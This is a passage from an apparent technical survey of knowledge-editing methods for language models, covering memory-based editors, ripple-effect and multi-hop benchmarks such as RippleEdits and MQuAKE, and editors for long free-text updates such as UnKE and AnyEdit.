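The masks reduce interference but can't eliminate it. With 1,000 edits that each use 4,096 of 14,336 columns, each column is used by about 286 edits on average. This overlap probably explains part of the decline at 15,000. The problem is worse in WISE because it puts all edits into one matrix of fixed size.

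GRACE's 37% may also reflect almost no improvement, because the unedited Llama-3-8B scored 35.9% on reworded zsRE questions in the HiEdit tests. Fang and colleagues report a generalization score of 2% for GRACE after 1,000 zsRE edits on the same model. The two papers may have scored answers or configured GRACE differently. GRACE and WISE also do worse when the model has to generate the whole answer by itself.

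### Better matching for larger stores

*NeuralDB* (Fei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) again uses a list of vectors, this time with keys and residuals from locate-then-edit methods as its entries. The design is based on the observation that a MEMIT update already works much like a lookup. Fei, Shi and colleagues measured how such an update weights the edits' residuals, and found that it put nearly all the weight on a fact's own residual when the input was an edited fact, and almost none on any residual when the input was unrelated text.

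NeuralDB replaces the weight change with a lookup. If a query's key matches a stored key closely enough, the program adds the residual stored with that key to the layer's output. Otherwise it adds nothing. Users can add, change or delete single entries. Fei and colleagues tested 10,000 facts from zsRE and CounterFact on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and report that scores fell by about 3% as the number of facts rose from 2,000 to 10,000. They then extended the test to 100,000 facts, the largest test of any editor in this family, and report that precision stayed high and general language ability was intact.

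HoReN keeps GRACE's codebook but changes how it compares queries with keys. Fang and colleagues argue that the direction of a key identifies the fact, while its length varies with the wording. They scale all keys and queries to length one and match them by cosine similarity, with a threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 depending on the model. Before the comparison, HoReN moves the query $q$ slightly toward the stored keys. With the keys as rows of $K$, it computes

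$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, qK^{\top}), \qquad q' \propto 0.9\,q + 0.1\,\frac{pK}{\|pK\|}, \qquad \beta = 20,$$

and scales $q'$ to length one. A rewording is usually much closer to one key than to the others, so $p$ concentrates on that key and the query moves toward it. An unrelated query is about equally far from all keys and barely moves. The step comes from Hopfield networks, a type of memory model that retrieves a stored pattern by repeatedly moving a query toward it. HoReN takes only one small step, since repeating it would pull unrelated queries toward stored keys as well.

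With 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3.1-8B, cosine matching raised generalization from 7% to 33%, and the extra step raised it to 93%. But the step may be less important than this suggests. If $p$ puts all its weight on one key, the step raises a cosine similarity of 0.82 to about 0.85, which with a threshold of 0.85 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.82. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether a lower threshold would have worked as well.

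HoReN's reliability, generalization and locality all stayed above 89% after 50,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3.1-8B. The results were weaker on WikiBigEdit, whose locality questions share subjects and relations with the edits. With 500 to 3,000 edits, generalization was 75% to 77% and locality was 63% to 68%. On GPT-OSS-20B, where Fang and colleagues had to attach the codebook to an attention layer, generalization was 66% to 69%.

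### What the added parts cost

Storage grows with the number of edits, except in editors with a fixed side memory. Edits stored as text take up the least space. SERAC uses about 3 kilobytes per edit, though its two extra networks added about half a gigabyte in the zsRE test. Edits stored as vectors take up more. On Llama-3-8B, a NeuralDB entry would consist of a key with 14,336 numbers and a residual with 4,096, so a store of 100,000 facts would contain about 1.8 billion numbers, compared with 8 billion weights in the model.

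Fang and colleagues report 4.08 million parameters per 1,000 edits for HoReN and estimate that it takes up more space than WISE beyond about 14,000 to 15,000 edits. Their figure is close to one vector of 4,096 numbers per edit, so they seem to have counted the values but not the keys. If so, HoReN would become larger than WISE well before 14,000 edits. WISE saves this space but forgets more edits as a result.

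The lookup also takes time. GRACE made a small T5 model 1.32 times slower with a codebook of about 4,500 entries. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that this slowdown stayed constant as the codebook grew, because a processor can compare a query with all the keys at once if they fit in memory. Larger stores can use an index to avoid comparing the query with every entry. *HyperPatch* (2026) reports that indexed search reduced total query time from 106 to 4.1 seconds in its largest test, with similar accuracy. SERAC's faster classifier added 5 milliseconds to an 87-millisecond query on zsRE. Queries within the scope of an edit took 31 milliseconds, because the smaller second model answered them.

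Routing errors are harder to avoid because a looser rule catches more rewordings but also more unrelated queries. The right threshold also depends on the model. WISE kept 100% locality on both Llama models in the tests above, but Fang and colleagues measured 60% after 1,000 edits on Qwen-2.5-7B. Even a correct match may not help with a question that depends on the edited fact only indirectly. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, using GRACE to change the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID doesn't update the answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

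The edits are easy to undo by removing the added part, and an operator can inspect a GRACE codebook to see which entry produced an answer. But anyone who copies only the original weights gets the old facts, and software that runs the model must support the extra lookup. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system, after which the operator could empty the store of edits. This would move the edits into the weights but bring back the risk of changing other facts.

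## What an edit does to related facts (from 2023)

After an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, other answers should change too. The president's spouse should now be Melania Trump, and the president's party should be Republican. The answer to "What office does Donald Trump hold?" should also change, although the question doesn't mention the United States. Trump's birthplace should still be New York City and Biden's should still be Scranton, but the answer to "Where was the current president born?" should change because it depends on who is president.

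Two benchmarks from 2023 test how an edit affects related facts. RippleEdits covers several kinds of facts closely related to the edited one, and MQuAKE uses questions that connect as many as four facts.

### RippleEdits

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) defined six kinds of test. Their main example is an invented edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

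| Test | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Update facts that follow by a rule | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | Combine the new fact with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Reach the new fact from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
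| Subject aliasing | Apply the edit to other names of the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Keep the other objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep the subject's other facts | Prince's mother is the same |

The abstract lists 5,000 edits, but the three parts described in the paper add up to 4,000. These are 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false facts about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test queries on average, depending on the part. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only queries that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

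The weight editors averaged between 38% and 66% across models and parts of the benchmark. Aliases caused little trouble, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. The results on GPT-2 XL were much lower for four of the other tests:

| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
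| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

The last column is the most worrying. The model got all these facts right before the edit, so an editor without side effects would score 100%. After an edit with any of the three editors, it got more than 60% of the tested facts about the same subject wrong. CounterFact's locality prompts don't measure this damage because they are about other subjects.

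Cohen and colleagues compared these editors with a simple in-context baseline, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a sentence such as "Imagine that Donald Trump would have been the president of the United States" before the question. Unlike IKE, the baseline includes no demonstrations. Averaged over the three parts, it scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA-7B. On the facts about random subjects, LLaMA-7B scored 82.5% with the baseline and 48.7% with ROME.

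Each method is scored only on cases where its own edit succeeded, so these averages don't all cover the same edits. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edits succeeded in between 18 and 99 of 100 RippleEdits cases, depending on the model and method. Small differences on this benchmark therefore mean little, though selection alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 29 points.

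The failures also vary in type. Cohen and colleagues labeled 200 wrong answers for each method. Of ROME's failures on LLaMA-7B, 20.5% were the old answer, 45% were evasive answers such as "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong or unrelated answers. With the in-context baseline, 71% were evasive and only 18% were wrong or unrelated. Most failed edits therefore changed the model's answer about the related fact instead of leaving the old one in place.

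Edited models got fewer logical consequences right when the edited fact was about a popular subject. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have many more connected facts that an edit must change.

### Why reversed questions fail

Changing a model's answer to "The president of the United States is" to "Donald Trump" doesn't update its continuation of "Donald Trump is the president of". The subject of the second prompt is Donald Trump, and a ROME or MEMIT edit to the United States barely changes the layer's output for the "Donald Trump" key. Even a large change wouldn't help, because the edit adds a vector that makes "Donald Trump" more probable, and the correct continuation is "the United States".

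A symmetric relation such as sibling therefore takes two edits, one for each person. Putting the fact in the prompt avoids this problem, since both names are there whichever one the question mentions. BAKE, another 2023 benchmark, specifically tests reversed questions.

### MQuAKE and MeLLo

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether a model can use an edited fact in a longer chain of facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. To build each question, the researchers took a chain of two to four linked facts from Wikidata, using 37 common relations and only the most common entities. They changed at least one fact and followed the new chain to find the new answer. GPT-3.5 then wrote three versions of the question without naming the people or places in the middle of the chain. A model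 passes if it answers any of the three correctly.

The larger part of MQuAKE, MQuAKE-CF, contains over 9,000 cases with edits that insert false facts. MQuAKE-T contains 1,868 cases based on real changes over time. Most later papers use a 3,000-case subset of MQuAKE-CF.

*MQuAKE* reports that unedited GPT-J correctly answered 43.4% of the questions in MQuAKE-CF, which require chaining several facts together. After the facts were edited with ROME, it gave the right new answer to only 7.6%, even though such editors usually handle rewordings of the edited fact well. In a later test on a subset of the same data, another editor, PMET, had 88% reliability on the edited facts but only 16% accuracy on the chained questions.

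The researchers behind MQuAKE also proposed MeLLo, a memory-based editor that stores the edits as text. It uses prompts to guide the model through these steps:

1. The model writes the first sub-question, such as "Who is the president of the United States?", and a provisional answer, "Joe Biden".
2. A retrieval program finds the stored edit that is closest to the sub-question.
3. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer. Here it does, so the model changes the answer to "Donald Trump".
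4. The model uses this answer to write the next sub-question, "Who is Donald Trump's spouse?", and repeats the process until it reaches the end of the chain.

Each step requires only one fact, so the model never has to combine a new fact with old ones internally. But the retrieval program always returns the closest edit, even when none is relevant, and the model must then detect that the edit doesn't apply.

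### Errors in MQuAKE

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* that many of MQuAKE's labels were wrong because the edits in one case often changed the right answer to another. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another relies on his original citizenship. Applying the edits from all 3,000 cases in the common subset together causes this problem in 998 of them. If a researcher applies the edits from only 100 cases and tests locality on the rest, 2,013 of those have wrong labels. Most earlier papers tested only the edited cases, so wrong labels on unedited cases didn't affect their scores.

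In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three versions of the question also left out part of the chain. One question was supposed to ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but asked for Mohler's own religion, so an edit to his employer can't affect the answer.

*DeepEdit* (2024) had already removed conflicting cases, which left 2,002. Zhong and colleagues instead kept the dataset at full size, correcting directly contradictory edits, replacing duplicates, and having Llama-3.1-405B rewrite all the questions. When they retested nearly all the available multi-hop editors, they found that many relied on peculiarities of the original dataset. Their own simpler method, GWalk, avoids this and scored higher. Existing methods also often retrieved an unrelated edit when a sub-question needed an unedited fact, a mistake that can go unnoticed when only edited cases are tested.

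The correction therefore matters most for comparisons of methods that handle many edits together. When a researcher edits and tests one case at a time, conflicts between cases can't explain failures, though incomplete questions may explain some of them.

### Facts that later layers still hold

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the failed chains. For example, if an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, the model answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

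The second question doesn't mention Spain, so the model must first identify the country. Zhang and colleagues traced this process in GPT-J by converting the last token's hidden state after each layer into word probabilities. The signal for the unnamed country peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Removing the country's signal from the hidden state made the correct answer less probable, most clearly in layers 17 to 19. Removing an unrelated word had no such effect.

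This suggests that the model looks up the second fact at the end of the prompt, in later MLP layers. Editors such as ROME, MEMIT and PMET change earlier layers, using a key from the named subject. So an edited fact should work as the first step of a two-step question but not as the second. Zhang and colleagues found this with PMET, whose accuracy was 64.3% when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second.

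The evidence that MLP layers do this lookup is less direct. Zhang and colleagues removed the country's signal from each MLP output and found an effect in layers 17 to 21, but they measured it only in the output of the layer they had changed. This doesn't show that the layer used the country to find the answer. Results from their editor, IFMET, support the idea better.

IFMET makes each edit twice. It first uses PMET to edit the early layers with the usual prompt, "The capital city of Spain is". It then finds a fact whose answer is Spain, either in Wikidata or by querying the model, and builds a two-step prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". It uses this prompt to edit later layers.

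On 3,000 MQuAKE questions, with prompts that told GPT-J to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 17.0% with PMET to 31.0% with IFMET. For edits at the end of the chain, it rose from 11.9% to 35.2%. In a smaller test, PMET scored 15.9% and the full IFMET method, which uses a two-step prompt on later layers, scored 28.4%. Using the two-step prompt on early layers gave 15.1%, and using the ordinary prompt on later layers gave 17.7%, so the improvement depends on combining the two-step prompt with the later layers.

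IFMET's two-step prompts came from the facts in MQuAKE, so some may resemble the test questions. After IFMET's edits, the model still gave the old answer to 21.3% of the questions.

CaKE, a 2025 method, addresses the same problem with training examples that require the model to use the new fact as a step in reasoning, so that it learns to retrieve the fact during reasoning as well. The in-context baseline is less affected because attention can retrieve the new fact from the prompt in any layer.

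### UniEdit and EchoEdit

RippleEdits and MQuAKE use a few dozen relations each. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 fields of knowledge, from natural science to the humanities, with 311,000 entries. Each entry has one edit, one question whose answer depends on the edit and one whose answer doesn't.

To build the questions, a program samples chains of facts from Wikidata. A chain that contains the whole edited triple gives a question whose answer depends on the edit. A chain that contains at most part of the triple, such as the same subject with another relation, gives a locality question. DeepSeek-V3 turns the chains into sentences. One question can combine several difficulties, for instance an alias, a reversed relation and an extra reasoning step. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include AlphaEdit, a later weight editor designed for long sequences:

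| Editor | Reliability | Dependent questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 51.8% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% | 95.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 51.9% | 100% |
| SERAC | 99.0% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| IKE | 93.5% | 89.5% | 80.8% |

ROME and GRACE didn't improve the answers to dependent questions at all, while plain fine-tuning raised them by 17 points. IKE and SERAC did best because the model or its helper network receives the edit as text, but they also changed more answers that should have stayed the same. SERAC's result also depends on broad training data. When Chen and colleagues trained five versions of it, each on a single field, these did much worse on dependent questions.

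Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoEdit*, try to work out the consequences of an edit before answering questions. Their system collects facts near the edited one from Wikidata and adds related facts from the model's own knowledge. A language model then writes a rule for which of these facts to change, keep or delete. A smaller planning model, trained to imitate a larger one, splits the user's question into sub-questions, which the system answers using the updated collection. Shi and colleagues report that EchoEdit clearly outperformed existing methods on MQuAKE and RippleEdits.

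In the worked example, the collection wrongly gives Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and Kenyan as his nationality. An edit corrects the birthplace to Hawaii, and the rule then changes his nationality to American. The rule gives the right result for Obama but wouldn't for everyone, because many people are not citizens of the country where they were born.

### When an edit doesn't determine its consequences

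Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this difficulty is general. Editing researchers want a model's knowledge to stay consistent after a change, a problem philosophers call belief revision. But a new fact is often compatible with several states of the world. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the edit wouldn't specify the new address.

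Edit requests also lack context. "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or explanation, so it is unclear whether someone moved the tower or it was never in Seattle. The two readings have different consequences for Seattle's history. Other consequences are probabilistic. For example, learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

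RippleEdits has a problem of this kind. In its main example, giving Prince a new sibling, Carminowe, leaves Prince's mother unchanged. But one of the rules that Cohen and colleagues describe for generating tests assigns siblings the same mother. Under that rule, the edit could change either Prince's mother or Carminowe's. The two could also be half-brothers, and the edit doesn't determine which of these possibilities holds.

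Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs to revise. A model trained on text by many authors may reproduce different authors' views in different contexts, so it is unclear whose view an edit should change. Training to predict the next word never directly teaches a model how to revise what it knows. An edit may therefore fail to carry over to related facts because of the editing method, or because the model had no consistent set of beliefs.

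Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing edits about events after a model's training data ends. They can then take the right answers from real events, as with the recent facts in RippleEdits and the real changes in MQuAKE-T. Hase and colleagues consider this promising but doubt that such edits represent corrections of older, misunderstood facts. Researchers can also write down which facts follow from which. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024) does this with logical rules and includes 2,947 test questions about consistency. This makes the expected answers explicit, but someone still has to choose the rules.

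Hase and colleagues instead built an artificial world in which the correct consequences of an edit are known exactly. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and defined how some facts depend on others. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They generated sentences about this world, trained a small language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. If an edit changes where a person studied, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability each occupation should now have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these values, so the edits did not spread correctly to related facts.

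## Long texts, other languages and images (from 2023)

The editors described so far mostly take a short English prompt with a named subject and an answer of a few tokens, but updates often come in other forms. A news article about a new president contains many facts, people ask about the president in other languages, and someone may show a model a photo and ask who it is.

### The same update as a triple and as a paragraph

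Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, gave editors the same update in three forms: a single triple, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak); a paragraph containing that fact, such as the opening of Sunak's Wikipedia page; and a list of all the triples that ChatGPT extracted from the paragraph. Two of their three datasets pair false facts from CounterFact and MQuAKE with paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Wikipedia. The other dataset, WikiUpdate, contains real changes since April 2021, with paragraphs from Wikipedia.

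The table gives editing accuracy on GPT-J. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. IKE's row shows the higher-scoring of its two settings.

| Editor | CounterFact, triple | CounterFact, paragraph | CounterFact, extracted triples | WikiUpdate, triple | WikiUpdate, paragraph | WikiUpdate, extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.7% | 2.7% | 21.0% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
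| LoRA | 86.0% | 17.9% | 21.2% | 91.5% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| ROME | 99.6% | – | 16.7% | 99.6% | – | 2.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.5% | – | 16.3% | 99.8% | – | 2.3% |
| IKE | 89.6% | 74.2% | 47.1% | 99.1% | 76.1% | 29.4% |

ROME and MEMIT can't take a paragraph as input because they need a subject. Extracting triples gives them one, but often the wrong one. In the Sunak example, all three triples that Wu and colleagues print have Sunak as their subject, including (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom). ROME would write this fact at the key for "Sunak", but the test question is who heads the government of the United Kingdom, which is the reversed-question problem again. Several triples about Sunak also share a key, so MEMIT partly averages their values.

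The extraction must also lose or garble some of the facts, because these problems can't explain the whole drop. IKE puts the facts in the prompt, where neither direction nor shared keys should matter much, yet it scored far lower with extracted triples than with the paragraph.

### Why one key can't carry a paragraph

*Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about Charles Strachey's main contributions to British politics and law in the 19th century, which takes a paragraph to answer correctly. An editor like ROME would compute its key at "Strachey", before the model has processed the rest of the question, so the key would be the same for a question about his childhood.

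Moving the edit to the last token of the question would let the key reflect the whole question, but making only this change worsens ROME and MEMIT. On KEBench, a set of questions about single facts, Deng and colleagues found that it lowered ROME's score from 77.9% to 44.1% and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%. On reworded questions, ROME's score fell from 68.4% to 23.6%.

Long answers are a separate difficulty because one added vector has to make every token of the new text probable. If it gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 99%, the whole text has a probability of 37%. At 95% per token, this falls to 0.6%. Later tokens are also further from the edited position, which tends to weaken the edit's influence on them.

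Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, tested how the length of the target text affects editing in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by cutting texts to different lengths. With longer texts, disturbing the prompt changed the probability of the target text less, and edits succeeded less often. The performance of MEMIT and AlphaEdit dropped sharply beyond about 30 tokens. Code and mathematical derivations were also harder to insert than triples, apparently because the unedited model gives them a very low probability.

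Jiang and colleagues call this limit the efficacy barrier and state it as a proposition. But their formula only gives the condition for a successful edit, which is that the new text becomes more probable than every alternative. They don't derive a maximum length, so the evidence for a barrier comes from the experiments.

### UnKE: training a whole layer at the last token

Deng and colleagues' method, UnKE, edits at the last token of the question and can change all the weights of one transformer layer, including attention. It treats the model's first seven layers as a key generator and the remaining layers as a value generator. The key is the hidden state $h_n$ at the last token after layer 7, not the vector that enters an MLP matrix.

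UnKE first freezes the model and uses gradient descent to find a shift $\delta$ that makes the new text $a$ probable after the question $q$:

$$h^* = h_n + \delta, \qquad \delta = \arg\min_{\delta'}\; -\log P\big(a \mid q,\; h_n \to h_n + \delta'\big).$$

It then trains layer 7 so that the layer produces $h^*$ by itself. If $\hat h$ is the output of the changed layer, the loss is

$$\sum_{\text{sample text}} \|\hat h - h\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{j<n} \|\hat h_j - h_j\|^2 \;+\; \|\hat h_n - h^*\|^2 .$$

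The first term keeps the layer's output the same on randomly chosen pretraining text, the second keeps it the same for the earlier tokens of the question, and the third makes the edit. Without the second term, the similarity in meaning between the model's answers and the target texts fell from 99.6 to 21.2 on a scale that normally runs to 100.

Deng and colleagues also built UnKEBench, a benchmark of questions with long answers. The table shows results for single edits to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. ROUGE-L measures how much of the target text the answer reproduces in the same order. The last column shows scores for factual correctness on smaller questions about the text.

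| Editor | ROUGE-L, original question | ROUGE-L, reworded question | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.1 | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 41.0 | 38.8 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 85.1 | 85.3 | 34.5 |
| IKE without demonstrations | 39.4 | 35.8 | 94.6 |
| UnKE | 98.7 | 77.7 | 42.5 |

UnKE reproduces the text almost perfectly when given the original question, but LoRA does better on reworded versions. On the smaller questions, every method that changes weights does far worse than IKE, which puts the text in the prompt. Deng and colleagues compare this to cheating, because the model's own knowledge stays the same. That objection matters for research on how models store facts, but less for a user who only needs correct answers.

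UnKE's design is based on the view that long texts are stored across many layers and in attention as well as MLP weights. The evidence for this is weak. Deng and colleagues found that MEMIT's results depended little on which layers it edited and concluded that knowledge isn't local. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already shown that editing a layer can work well even when the model doesn't store the fact there, so an edit's success doesn't show where the fact is stored. When UnKE trained only the MLP weights of layer 7, its ROUGE-L was still 93.2, more than twice MEMIT's. Most of its advantage over MEMIT must therefore come from something other than the attention weights, such as training the layer by gradient descent.

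### AnyEdit: one chunk after another

AnyEdit keeps the key-value update but divides the text among many keys. It works in four steps:

1. Split the new text $Y$ into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$, either with a fixed number of tokens each or at sentence boundaries.
2. For each chunk, take the token just before it as the place to edit. For the first chunk this is the end of the prompt, and for later ones it is the last token of the previous chunk.
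3. Feed the model the prompt $X$ and all the earlier chunks, and find the shift $\delta_k$ at that token which makes the next chunk probable:
$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P\big(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1},\; h_k \to h_k + \delta\big).$$
4. Collect the keys and target values for all chunks and write them into the weights together, as MEMIT does for a batch of facts.

This turns one long edit into a batch of short ones. When the edited model answers the question, the first key makes it write the first chunk. The end of that chunk produces the second key, which leads to the second chunk, and so on.

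Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on UnKEBench with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again making one edit at a time. AnyEdit\* is a version of AnyEdit that trains a whole layer, as UnKE does.

| Editor | ROUGE-L, original question | ROUGE-L, reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| MEMIT | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 42.8 | 38.3 |
| AnyEdit | 94.9 | 80.0 |
| UnKE | 91.0 | 67.0 |
| AnyEdit\* | 98.8 | 82.6 |

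MEMIT and AnyEdit use the same kind of weight update, so the jump from 38.0 to 94.9 is good evidence that dividing the text helps. Adding the procedure to MEMIT raised the time per edit on this benchmark only from 16 to 21 seconds. AnyEdit is still weak on reworded questions in harder data. On the CounterFact part of AKEW, its ROUGE-L on the same model fell from 95.1 for original questions to 43.5 for reworded ones.

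Fixed windows can cut a text in awkward places, such as the middle of a function definition. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the surprisal of every token, $-\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, and starts new chunks at the highest peaks, which often mark the beginning of a new idea. It otherwise works like AnyEdit. The aim is to make the keys less alike, because similar keys interfere with one another. The average similarity in meaning between chunks fell modestly, from 0.594 with fixed windows to 0.509, and the keys also became less similar.

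### Reciting a text without knowing its facts

In AnyEdit, the key for a later chunk depends on the text before it, so a question about a fact in the middle of the text may never produce that key. A model could then recite a biography perfectly but fail to say where the person was born.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found this pattern when they asked edited models about single facts in the text instead of asking for the whole text. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit receives triples extracted from the text, while fine-tuning trains one MLP module on the full text.

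| Editor | AKEW, sentences to complete | UnKEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| AnyEdit | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 17.1 |
| AlphaEdit on extracted triples | 34.7 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 44.5 |

AnyEdit and UnKE barely differ from the unedited model. Their near-perfect scores in the earlier tests therefore show that the model can reproduce a text when given the right question, but are little evidence of whether it can use the facts. Deng and colleagues' own results suggested the same, with a score of 42.5 on smaller questions, though they give no score for the unedited model.

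Fine-tuned models have a milder form of the problem. When recalling facts from the end of a text, they had ROUGE scores up to 56% lower than for facts from the beginning. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model had tied each fact to the text before it. To test this, they put that text back in front of the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer almost recovered, so the model had learned the fact but needed the context to retrieve it.

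Simple remedies did not work. Training on each sentence separately slightly improved accuracy on later facts but reduced it on earlier ones, perhaps because a sentence that begins with "he" does not make clear on its own who it is about. Training on paraphrases lowered accuracy throughout the text.

Zhou and colleagues' editor, COIN, adds a loss that compares two predictions for every token. One uses all the preceding text and the other only the last $k$ tokens:

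$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\Big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\;\Big\|\;P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\Big).$$

Reducing this difference makes the model depend less on distant context. A second loss limits changes along directions common in ordinary keys, much as $C$ does in ROME. With COIN, ROUGE fell by 22.9% from the first facts in a text to the last, compared with 41.8% for fine-tuning. Some of the problem remains, perhaps partly because the window is fixed and some facts may need more context than others.

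### Texts that arrive one after another

The tests of UnKE and AnyEdit above restore the model after every edit. *EvoEdit* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRLF-Bench, a benchmark for testing what happens when free-text edits accumulate. Its 16,835 requests are texts of about 142 words each. Cao and colleagues took facts with dates from Wikidata, had GPT-4o-mini write them up as fluent text, and then had language models change the texts to contradict what a model could have learned in training.

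Each request comes with questions at four levels. The first asks the model to fill in a gap in the original text, and the second rewords a statement from that text. The third adds a condition, such as a date. The fourth takes several steps to answer, such as finding a person's next employer and working out from two dates how long they stayed there.

The table gives results for Llama 3, averaged over the four levels and scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit again received extracted triples.

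| Editor | 100 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.9 | 60.4 |
| ROME | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| MEMIT | 36.4 | 15.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 39.5 | 19.1 |
| MEND | 0.8 | 15.1 |
| EvoEdit | 64.9 | 64.9 |

These figures come from questions about each new text, so they measure how well the model learns, not how much it later forgets. After 100 edits, the model edited with MEMIT scored no better than the unedited model, so it had learned almost nothing from the triples. By 2,000 edits, the accumulated changes had also damaged it. The unedited model scored about 37, which shows that word overlap gives a good deal of credit for wrong answers, especially on the gap-filling questions, where that model scored 62.

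EvoEdit is a form of fine-tuning with two additions. It adds random noise to the token vectors during training so that the model relies less on exact wording. After each edit, it finds the weight matrices that matter most for the new text and replaces each one with a weighted average of its original, previous and new versions:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_0 + \gamma\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta\,\theta_t, \qquad \beta + \gamma + \eta = 1 .$$

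Cao and colleagues report that EvoEdit consistently beats the other methods, but on GPT-2 it scored 47.5 after 2,000 edits, while plain fine-tuning scored 56.3. On Llama 3, fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the gain over the unedited model.

In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran UnKE and AnyEdit on 500 UnKEBench texts in sequence. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UnKE had a ROUGE-L score of 8.1 and AnyEdit 15.9, while both scored more than 90 in the single-edit tests. The paper's own editor, also called ManiEdit, scored 39.4.

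ManiEdit also works chunk by chunk, but it cuts the text at tokens whose keys have a high value of $s = k^{\top}C^{-1}k$. This is the same quantity that decides how much of an edit MEMIT writes. The smallest disturbance to ordinary keys that still produces a full shift $r$ is

$$\frac{\|r\|^2}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k},$$

so a key that points in an unusual direction is cheaper to edit. Replacing these cuts with fixed windows lowered ManiEdit's ROUGE-L on reworded questions by 4.6 points on average. ManiEdit protects earlier edits with a null-space projection, which keeps new changes away from the old keys. Even so, a score of 39.4 means that the model reproduces much of the text wrongly or not at all.

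Most of these comparisons test whether the model learns the new text more than they test what else the edit changes. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, noted that free-text editing lacked locality tests and added them to UnKEBench and the CounterFact part of AKEW.

### Commonsense and concepts

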